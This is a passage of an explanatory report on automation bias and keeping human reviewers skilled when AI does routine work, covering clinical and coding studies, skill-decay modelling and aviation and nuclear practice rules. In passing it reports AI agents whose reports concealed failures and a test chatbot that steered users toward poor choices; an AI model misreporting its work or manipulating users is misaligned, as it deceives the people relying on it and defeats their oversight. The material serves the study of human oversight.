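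The 2010 review shows that experts are susceptible to automation bias, but the bias may still be much weaker in experts than in beginners. Measuring the difference requires giving the same wrong advice to people at several levels of experience.

### Wrong advice at different levels of experience

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identifies a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first ten ratings correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

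| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that only looked at those cases would have seen no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, moderate experience made little difference. The very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got most of the images wrong.

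The effect may be larger or smaller in real clinics. Radiologists who noticed several of the 12 errors may have become more suspicious than they would be of a product that rarely fails, but they may also have taken less care than usual because no patient depended on their answers. The figures also compare wrong advice only with right advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong AI advice made 223 healthcare professionals significantly less accurate than they had been without AI.

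In 2013, Povyakalo and colleagues reported that a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms helped weaker readers and hindered stronger ones. This seems to contradict Dratsch's later experiment, in which the most experienced radiologists were misled least. But the two aids could mislead people in different ways. Dratsch's radiologists saw a wrong rating, which they could compare with the image. A program that marks suspicious areas can also mislead by leaving a cancer unmarked, and a strong reader is most likely to have found that cancer without help. Experience may therefore protect people better against wrong advice than against an aid's failure to mark a cancer, although two studies of such different aids cannot establish this.

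The most favourable evidence for experience comes from skin diagnosis. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with an AI model and different kinds of explanation. Explanations written by a language model had the largest effects on lay people, whose accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

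Xu's explanation is that an expert can test a rationale against existing knowledge, whereas a less experienced person treats the rationale as part of the evidence. The comparison with students supports this, because the students had medical knowledge but much less practice. But the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, and explanations from a language model made this effect particularly strong.

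### Physicians checking a language model

For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. The physicians answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone before seeing a language model's answer and passages it had retrieved from textbooks, guidelines and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own.

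Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse. The average is a poor measure of how well they caught the model's errors, but that can be calculated from the paper's counts. The table covers all 736 decisions, with some numbers obtained by subtraction.

| Model's answer | Physician's first answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
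| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The model was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physician ended with the right answer in 31 of them, about a third. In 17 others, the physician knew the right answer but abandoned it. In the remaining 44, the physician had already answered wrongly without help, so ignoring the model would not have led to the right answer. Not knowing the answer therefore kept these physicians from catching errors more often than automation bias did.

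Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the passages the model cited supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Citations are supposed to help people check an answer, and here they may have made a wrong answer look well founded. But the physicians themselves judged which passages were supportive, and those who already found the model's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The experiment therefore does not prove that the citations changed their minds.

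Chanda and colleagues point out that the physicians did not simply obey the model, since they resisted wrong advice about as often as they adopted right advice. But the physicians had unusually good conditions for resisting wrong advice, because they had already committed to an answer and had to examine the sources before they could revise it.

General training in AI does not seem to remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received a language model's advice with planted errors and others received advice without errors. All had completed AI training and could choose whether to consult the advice. Those given the advice with errors still diagnosed less accurately.

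### Developers reviewing code

Unlike these physicians, software developers can run the code and see what happens, but they also review far more material. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which developers using coding agents became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and then had trouble finding and fixing even simple problems. This resembles the loss of awareness that Endsley and Kiris found. Someone who has only approved a program has to work out why each part is there, which the engineer who wrote it would already know, before judging whether a part is wrong.

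Experienced developers also rely too much on agents when they work slightly outside their expertise, such as in an unfamiliar programming language. They know enough to follow the code but may not realise which of their habits no longer apply. The interviews show how experts' checking can become superficial, but they cannot measure the share of faults that experts miss.

Running tests does not fully solve this, because a model may have written the tests too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models wrote test suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. The models tended to invent requirements that were not in the specification. A developer who knows what the program is for could recognise such a requirement as unnecessary, while one who does not might have the agent change correct code until it passes the tests.

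### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through written cases and randomly gave half of them access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access gained little of its advantage.

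A later trial, cited in the 2026 study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found that GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance in patient care tasks. The 2026 study adds that the benefits may be larger when physicians are trained in AI or work with it more collaboratively. But it also reports signs of over-reliance among physicians who received AI suggestions during simulated consultations.

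In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians' final accuracy with the model's help was 82.6%, well above what they achieved alone but below the model's own 87.5% (644 of 736 decisions). They would have done about five points better by accepting every answer the model gave. They corrected the model's errors in 31 decisions, but in 67 others they ended with a wrong answer although the model was right.

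Those numbers also show why errors get harder to catch as an automated system improves. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or the model's was right, but not both, and the model's was right in 171 of them. A physician who knew only that the two answers differed would have done best to side with the model, but would then have missed its errors in the other 48 decisions, where the physician's first answer was right. To do better, a reviewer needs some sign that a particular answer is wrong, because general scepticism would also lead the reviewer to reject many good answers.

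This is a serious objection to pairing a person with every automated system, but it leaves open whether people are useful as a safeguard. An average counts all errors equally, whereas an organisation may accept several small mistakes to prevent one disaster. The questions also came from existing medical question sets and had settled answers, which favours a model. The argument for human checks mostly concerns failures that nobody planned for, and such tests contain few of them.

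### When the output leaves something out

A reviewer can see and question a wrong answer in AI output, but an omission is harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on AI agents whose reports concealed failures. If an agent cannot find a file it needs and leaves this out of its report, the user may see only an account of completed work and have no reason to ask about the file.

Omissions are also the most common errors in notes by AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the record. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. The doctor who conducted the consultation has a good chance of noticing that an allergy is missing from the note, but a colleague who reads it a month later may assume the patient has none.

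In one study, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review the drafts. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of the factual errors, which is poor protection against either kind. The similar rates are surprising, because people find it hard to notice what is missing. Perhaps the physicians knew what a reply to the patient should contain, which gave them something specific to look for.

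### Whether a second machine can find omissions

Organisations may try to make up for this with an automated reviewer. But language models are markedly weak at noticing omissions, as *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) showed with a simple task. Each of 14 models received an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and had to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software.

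The best model scored 71 out of 100 on average, on a measure that penalises both missed items and false ones. No model scored above 40 on the software changes. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of removing lines, the three models they tested this way scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on software changes.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. A removed line leaves nothing for the mechanism to relate to. When they put a placeholder where text was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. The models in the test are now old, and an ordinary file-comparison program could do the task perfectly. The result matters mainly because the same weakness appears in newer work where no such program would help.

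Fox and colleagues built that kind of test from medical consultations. They started with notes that recorded the important facts in a transcript, then removed one fact from some notes and added or altered something in others. A language model compared each note with the transcript in eight set-ups, which differed in whether it checked only for accuracy or also for completeness, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether the researchers asked it once or eight times. The model rated notes with an addition or alteration lower than their correct versions 79% to 94% of the time. It rated notes with an omission lower 50% to 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

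In practice, a reviewer has only one note and no correct version to compare it with. Under those conditions, the best scoring method flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. Asking for a simple verdict on whether the note was accurate and complete produced many more flags, but about a third of the complete notes were flagged too.

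The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One version of this method still found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Neither this version nor a more cautious one could reliably find an omission when the note mentioned the same fact under another heading.

Chen and colleagues found a similar gap when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

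Both 2026 studies probably underestimate what the best current systems can do. Fox and colleagues ran their basic checks without letting the model reason at length, and a model from another family caught about 20% of the notes that had omissions, with few false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that extended reasoning closed a related gap, in writing complete lists, when a simple rule determined what belonged on the list. It helped less reliably with software tests, where no such rule exists. Medical notes and project plans are more like software tests in this respect.

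A human reviewer and an automated one could still be useful together. If each caught a third of omissions and their misses were unrelated, the two would catch a little over half. But their misses may be related, because a doctor who knows that a checker has passed a note may read it less carefully.

### Which errors experience helps with

Experience protects most when a wrong answer conflicts with something the reviewer already knows and can check. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists could compare a suggested rating with the image, and they made about a third fewer errors than the inexperienced ones when the advice was wrong. Experience protects less when answers are hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, so they may check least where a second opinion would be most useful.

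Even experienced reviewers are also unlikely to catch an error they could not have found on their own. None of the dermatology physicians corrected the model on a question they had first got wrong themselves. In 17 cases, they first answered correctly but then failed to catch the model's error after seeing its answer. An organisation that wants people to catch a particular kind of error therefore has to know whether they can find it without the machine, and whether they still find it after seeing the machine's answer.

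## How much unaided skill to maintain

An organisation that tests its reviewers without the machine still has to decide what score is good enough. Unaided practice takes time away from faster, machine-assisted work, and the skill may never be needed if the machine keeps running. Gan and Gan therefore treat skill as a reserve that takes time to maintain. They model how large a reserve an organisation would choose to hold, and how large a reserve it would need to catch a given share of errors after the machine fails.

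### Why a better checker can leave people weaker

In the model, people look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. Each period, people lose some of their skill, and the organisation decides how much routine work to leave to them as practice and how much separate training to buy. It tries to minimise the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors.

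Skill improves error detection much less while a good checker is running. If people wrongly flag 5% of sound work, then by the model's formula the first unit of skill raises detection from 13% to 30% with no checker, and from 47% to 59% with the weakest checker in the illustration. With the strongest checker, detection is already above 99%, and the same unit adds about a quarter of a percentage point. An organisation that buys a better checker therefore gains less from practice and practises less. This happens in the main illustration even though managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full consequences of every missed error.

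The table shows what happens when the checker fails after a long period of working well.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

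These percentages are outputs of a model, not observations of any real organisation, and Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration.

Over a long run of working and interrupted periods, the organisation with the strongest of the three checkers still misses the fewest errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. The long-run average is therefore misleading if errors cluster in the interruptions, as they would if a software update both disabled the checker and introduced new faults.

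The organisation could instead set a minimum level of skill, such as being able to detect half of all errors whenever the checker fails. With the strongest checker, this minimum would add about 15% to its costs, but the total would still be about a third lower than with the intermediate checker, excluding the price of the checkers. The model therefore supports setting a minimum level of skill when buying a better checker, rather than refusing the checker.

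An organisation that doesn't bear all the harm it causes will keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

Gan and Gan assume that people and the checker supply independent evidence and that people make full use of both. In the experiments on people working with AI, however, the pair often did worse than the better of the two alone. If people added nothing while the checker worked, their skill would be valuable only during interruptions, so a better checker would not reduce its value. Even then, organisations would not keep larger reserves of skill. The one with the strongest checker is already close to this case, so the other two would keep about as little skill as it does.

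Some tools make expertise more valuable, for example by turning up odd findings that only an expert can interpret. A better tool of this kind would be a reason to practise more rather than less.

The quick recovery in the table also depends on the organisation knowing at once that the checker has failed. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, did not know that their receiver had lost its signal. The recovery also assumes that new training takes effect from the next period and costs the same however few experts are left. If people learn mainly from experienced colleagues, training should become slower and more expensive as those colleagues leave.

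The model also depends on figures that nobody has measured for most jobs. In the illustration, people lose 15% of their skill each period, and the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. An organisation whose checker was unavailable less often would have less reason to practise.

### Separating skill from suspicion

A detection rate alone is a poor measure of skill, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Gan and Gan use a standard measure from signal detection theory that separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm.

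Imagine that every piece of work gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Faulty work tends to look more suspicious than sound work, but the two overlap, so their scores form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer flags anything above a chosen threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

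The hit rate is the share of faulty work that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that the reviewer flags. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is −1.645.

When the strongest checker first fails, its organisation detects 21.5% of errors with 5% false alarms. Its sensitivity is −0.789 − (−1.645), or 0.856. If the reviewers lower their threshold and accept 20% false alarms, *z* for the false-alarm rate is −0.842. Their skill is unchanged, so *z*(hit rate) is 0.856 − 0.842, or 0.014, which means they detect 50.6% of errors.

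If 10 pieces of work in 1,000 are faulty, the reviewers now catch about five instead of two, but they also hold up about 200 sound pieces instead of 50. A hospital or software company might accept that for a day or two while it repairs the checker, but it could hardly work that way all year.

In the model, with 5% false alarms, detecting 90% of errors takes more than three times as much skill above the untrained level as detecting half of them. Detecting half takes a sensitivity of 1.645, and detecting 90% takes 2.926. Skill is measured by the square of sensitivity, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. After subtracting the 0.25 that untrained people would score, detecting half takes 2.46 units of skill and detecting 90% takes 8.31. Accepting 20% false alarms would reduce the skill needed to detect 90% to 4.26 units.

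An organisation can estimate its reviewers' sensitivity by giving them a mix of sound cases and cases with planted errors. A precise estimate needs many cases. Even with 100 of each, a sensitivity of 1.645 has a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the reviewers' true detection rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. Such a test can distinguish a team that falls far short of a 90% target from one that meets it, but it cannot show whether a team has declined slightly since last year. It also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

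### Skill that has to last until help arrives

Retraining people after the checker fails does not help with decisions they must make before the training takes effect. In Gan and Gan's example, an organisation needs 1 unit of skill, loses 10% of its current skill each period, and gets nothing from new training until four periods after the failure.

| Time since the failure | Skill, starting with 1 | Skill, starting with 1.372 |
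|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| One period | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Two periods | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Three periods | 0.729 | 1.000 |

New training begins to count at the fourth period, so the existing stock of skill has to cover four decisions. The first comes at the moment of failure, before any skill has faded, so the organisation has to allow for only three losses. It must therefore start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372. In general, it divides the skill it needs by the share that survives each period, and repeats the division for each period of the delay after the first.

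The extra 37% is measured in units of skill, not number of staff. With this margin, a team that must always detect at least half of all errors, at 5% false alarms, would be able to detect about 60% on the day the checker fails.

The starting stock needed rises quickly as the delay gets longer. At the same rate of loss, a delay of 12 periods would require about 3.2 times the minimum. Real delays can be very long. New nuclear weapons designers, for example, worked beside senior ones for about five years before they became useful. The organisation can hold a smaller stock if trainees are already due to qualify, if the interruption will be short, or if doing the work by hand during the interruption keeps people in practice.

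### Rules that require practice

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation already require some recent practice. *Subpart F—Licenses* of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires power reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work, including a full tour of the plant, under another operator's direction before returning. Operators of research and other non-power reactors need only four hours a quarter.

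Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and a written examination as part of a training programme that lasts up to two years. The standard programme requires them to practise certain events, on a simulator if necessary. They practise for a loss of coolant or electrical power every year. They practise only every two years for a failed nuclear instrument or a fault in an automatic control system that affects the reaction, although operators most need to doubt their equipment during these failures. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can approve a different programme if the plant designs it systematically around the job.

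The minimum number of shifts ensures that operators are present and up to date with the plant, but a quiet shift spent watching instruments gives little practice in handling a fault, so the simulator sessions and annual test have to make up for that. These rules may change. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a set of slides from February, lists the regulations on operators' licences among those under revision. In September, the commission proposed a broad overhaul of reactor rules that would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff", according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

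American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A pilot can meet this requirement while leaving almost everything between take-off and landing to the autopilot. In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand, but it did not find out whether they had.

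A 2016 audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight*, found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew manually. FAA officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine randomly chosen airlines the auditors visited had analysed their own data on autopilot use.

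Two of the airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of them allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. Formal evaluations did not necessarily reveal a pilot's unaided skill. A pilot who conducted them for the FAA said most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making mistakes while being graded.

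Asking pilots how much they practise would not have shown whether their skills were adequate. The auditors cited a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores when flying with only basic instruments were still below the FAA's standard.

The FAA replied that a rule it issued in 2013 would require more manual flying in training, including practice with unreliable airspeed readings, which the crew of Air France flight 447 had faced. The auditors were not satisfied because the FAA had not explained how it knew the new training would be enough.

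That criticism applies to both industries' minimums. Neither three landings nor seven shifts comes from a target for how many failures people should detect, though each may be a sensible amount of practice. Rules on AI are vaguer still. As Gan and Gan point out, the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people, but does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

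### When to let a skill go

Keeping every skill would be wasteful, because some tasks disappear. If tax and accounting rules became identical, for example, accountants would no longer need to track the differences between them. Automating a task, however, does not remove the need for it. The accounting firm's clients needed correct tax reports whether software or a person prepared them.

A backup may also be cheaper than a practised person. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has a second checker, can safely postpone the work or can bring in outside experts in time. An alarm comparing the *Royal Majesty*'s two positioning systems would probably have cost much less than keeping every officer alert to a rare failure. But the backup must not share the main system's weaknesses. A second AI model using the same faulty reference document is likely to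 repeat the first one's mistake.

Regulators sometimes accept a smaller role for people. The NRC's new licensing framework for advanced reactors allows smaller crews and remote operation, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*. The case for this is strongest for reactors that can shut down and cool themselves without human help, because their operators have less to do in an emergency.

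Human review can also make results worse. The physicians who checked a language model's answers on skin disease would have been right more often if they had accepted all of them. Practice on real cases can also harm patients. In randomised trials, AI raised the rate at which endoscopists found adenomas, so a patient whose doctor works without it for practice may be more likely to leave with a growth undetected. These are good reasons to practise on simulators or recorded cases and to limit when a person may overrule the machine, but weaker reasons to abandon the skill, because a machine's accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't help once it stops working.

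Whether to keep a skill depends largely on how soon someone has to act after a failure. An airline crew cannot stop in mid-air or wait for a specialist, so the pilots need enough skill to land safely on any flight. An accounting firm can usually correct a report later and hire consultants, so it can reasonably let most of its staff forget the details of depreciation.

How much skill to maintain also depends on whether practised people would do better than the backup. An organisation can test this by switching off the usual checker and giving the same cases to people who have kept in practice, people who have not, and the backup system. If practice makes no difference, or the backup does as well for less money, it has little reason to keep paying for practice. If practice does help, the organisation needs to know how quickly the skill fades and how long it takes to rebuild. It can more safely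 stop maintaining a skill that people can relearn from a manual in two weeks than one that takes years to relearn alongside an expert, since the experts may have retired by the time the skill is needed.

No such test can include a failure that nobody has imagined, and Gan and Gan do not claim that their method protects against one. Keeping more skill than the tests justify is insurance against these failures, though nobody knows how likely they are. It is easiest to defend where a missed error could kill many people and a small group can stay in practice cheaply.

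Postponing the work or calling in experts also requires somebody to notice that the machine has failed. The accounting firm could have hired consultants at any time, but Amy did not know that the balance sheet was missing an entry. A firm whose staff no longer need to calculate depreciation by hand may still need a few people who know which figures a correct balance sheet should contain.

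## Arranging AI-assisted work so that people keep learning and checking

When a firm keeps a few people because they know what a correct balance sheet contains, they too will lose that knowledge if they only approve what the software produces. The firm can give them practice by changing who judges a case first, what the AI shows them and who handles which work. Researchers have tested some of these arrangements, but mostly in single sessions, where they measured decision quality rather than whether people became better at checking.

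### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent one. Recording a judgement before seeing the answer counters deference to the AI and gives the reviewer practice at working cases out. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* recommends also noting at least one plausible alternative and asking what observation would show that the AI is wrong.

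Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, and it identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. Some people saw each suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think before relying on the machine.

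| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow the AI's mistakes, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. It did not improve their overall accuracy, and they found the system more complex. The three forcing designs gave similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait.

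A later trial found no clear benefit from having doctors judge a case before seeing the AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians were given written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Clinicians who answered first scored 75% alone and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, but chance could explain the difference between 82% and 85%. They did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine percentage points.

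This is weak evidence against judging first as a safeguard. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so clinicians could do well by following it. The trial included no deliberately wrong advice to test who would catch it.

Everett and colleagues also found that the clinicians' diagnoses could influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48% of cases when the AI had received them first, but in only 3% when it had not. A reviewer might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. To avoid this, the AI should produce its answer before it receives the reviewer's, and the software should hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has finished.

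Hiding the AI's answer can be harder than it sounds. In a study of German breast screening, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists knew before opening an image whether the AI had classified the case as normal, because their list of cases showed it. Some radiologists read the "normal" cases in the AI-supported viewer and then switched to other software for the rest.

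People sometimes defer less to a machine than to a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined radiologists who gave the second of two readings of a mammogram. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

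Among clinicians who followed Everett's instructions, those who answered before consulting the AI took about a minute and a half longer per case. But answering first may reassure the people affected. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants who read about medical consultations were averse to diagnostic AI unless the physician made an independent assessment before looking at its output.

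### Hints and questions instead of solutions

A tool can also leave part of the reasoning to the person. Hints avoided most of the harm that ready answers did to Turkish students' learning, and they may also help people check. In the two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Each person received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. These tasks were small enough for people to complete the reasoning themselves, and doing so is harder with a long contract.

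Asking people questions about longer AI output has a weaker record. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

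The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the what-if group accepted the most. This was the only statistically reliable difference in over-reliance, so neither exercise was clearly better than asking no questions. People still found the what-if questions more helpful, which suggests that an organisation should not choose such a tool by asking its users.

One of the paper's statistical models links the assumption questions to less accurate feedback. But in the same model, the faulty drafts appear easier to judge than the sound ones, which is the opposite of the raw results. The model's signs may be reversed, in which case the assumption questions would be linked to more accurate feedback.

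Demanding more effort did not help in *AI Watchdog* (2026) either. In this experiment, 150 people talked to a chatbot that steered them towards poor choices, such as a more expensive hotel with lower ratings. Without a warning, they followed 72% of its recommendations. A warning during the conversation reduced this to 54%. When the warning also required a written reply, they followed 63%, which was not reliably different from either of the other figures. A warning can therefore protect people without teaching them to spot manipulation themselves. The warnings did not make people better at pointing out the manipulative messages, and 80% of all participants never pointed out any.

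*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes an exercise called a "flip task" to teach people to judge evidence on their own. Suppose an AI concludes that there is too little evidence to judge a claim about a sports drink. A reviewer asked only whether the claim holds up can copy the AI's verdict. In a flip task, the reviewer instead chooses which change in how researchers gathered the evidence would alter the verdict. The theory predicts that people who practise this will judge new claims better months later, without the AI. This prediction needs testing, especially since Ghosh's somewhat similar what-if questions did so poorly. However, that experiment measured errors caught on the spot rather than learning.

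Every extra question takes time, and people who face too many may start answering without thinking. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) therefore suggest letting routine work through and demanding a justification only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. This works poorly if the system rates its own uncertainty, because it may be confident and wrong.

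### Working without the AI and rehearsing its failures

Answering questions about an AI's draft does not give people practice in writing one. To prevent skill decay, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task itself without AI, or alternate between doing it with and without AI. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the system assigning work occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to an AI.

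The best evidence for having people do some cases unaided is indirect. Recent practice predicted how precisely airline pilots flew by hand, but we can't infer from this how many unaided cases a lawyer or programmer needs. Unaided work is also slower and may be worse for the client. An organisation can limit the harm by running the AI after the person has finished and comparing the results before sending anything to the client. It should also choose some of the cases at random, because people may pick the easy ones if they choose for themselves.

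Routine work gives people little practice at handling a breakdown. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, learned his navigation system on routine voyages. Simulations can provide this practice, and they should use the team's normal software and documents because skills carry over best between similar conditions.

The rehearsal should also include unannounced failures. If a manager announces that the AI is off, the team practises taking over but doesn't practise noticing that something is wrong. A scenario in which the AI keeps producing fluent drafts but starts leaving out one clause would test both skills. Building such scenarios takes experts' time.

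### Planting errors to test reviewers

Organisations can also test attention during everyday work by planting known errors in the AI's output and seeing whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or retrain. This test is more informative than counting how often reviewers reject the AI's work, because a low rejection rate could mean either careless reviewers or good output.

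Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors to check reviewers, but they do not test the method. It measures whether a reviewer catches those particular errors, but reviewers may learn to recognise the style of the person who plants them. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, and the organisation also has to count how often reviewers flag work that is correct.

Somebody has to remove the planted errors before the work reaches a client. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also a form of surveillance. A manager could use the results to decide pay or promotion, which would give reviewers a reason to concentrate on finding the planted errors rather than on doing the job well.

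### Giving beginners work that teaches them

Beginners need more than tests of attention, because they may never have learned the skill. Tomašev and colleagues propose software that tracks each junior's progress and assigns tasks slightly beyond what the junior can already do. The AI would at first supply a template or a partial solution, then give less help as the junior improves. They prefer this to having juniors watch an AI work. Evidence from surgery supports them: trainees who mainly watched the surgeon at the robot's console learned very little.

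Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, propose sorting medical trainees' tasks into categories. They argue that trainees lose skill, or fail to gain it, when they put a task in the wrong category.

| Category | Who does the task |
|---|---|
| Substitute | The AI, because the trainee does not yet know enough to do or check it |
| Aid | The trainee, who weighs the AI's suggestions |
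| Complement | The AI and a trainee already skilled at the task, who achieve more together than either could alone |
| Non-negotiable | The trainee, with help from a human expert instead of AI |

The scheme relies on trainees to judge their own knowledge, which beginners do badly. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done when examining virtual patients. A senior colleague should therefore help choose the category. Someone else also has to check the "substitute" tasks, since these are by definition tasks the trainee cannot check. Neither this scheme nor the DeepMind proposal comes with a trial, and both require an employer to accept slower work from juniors.

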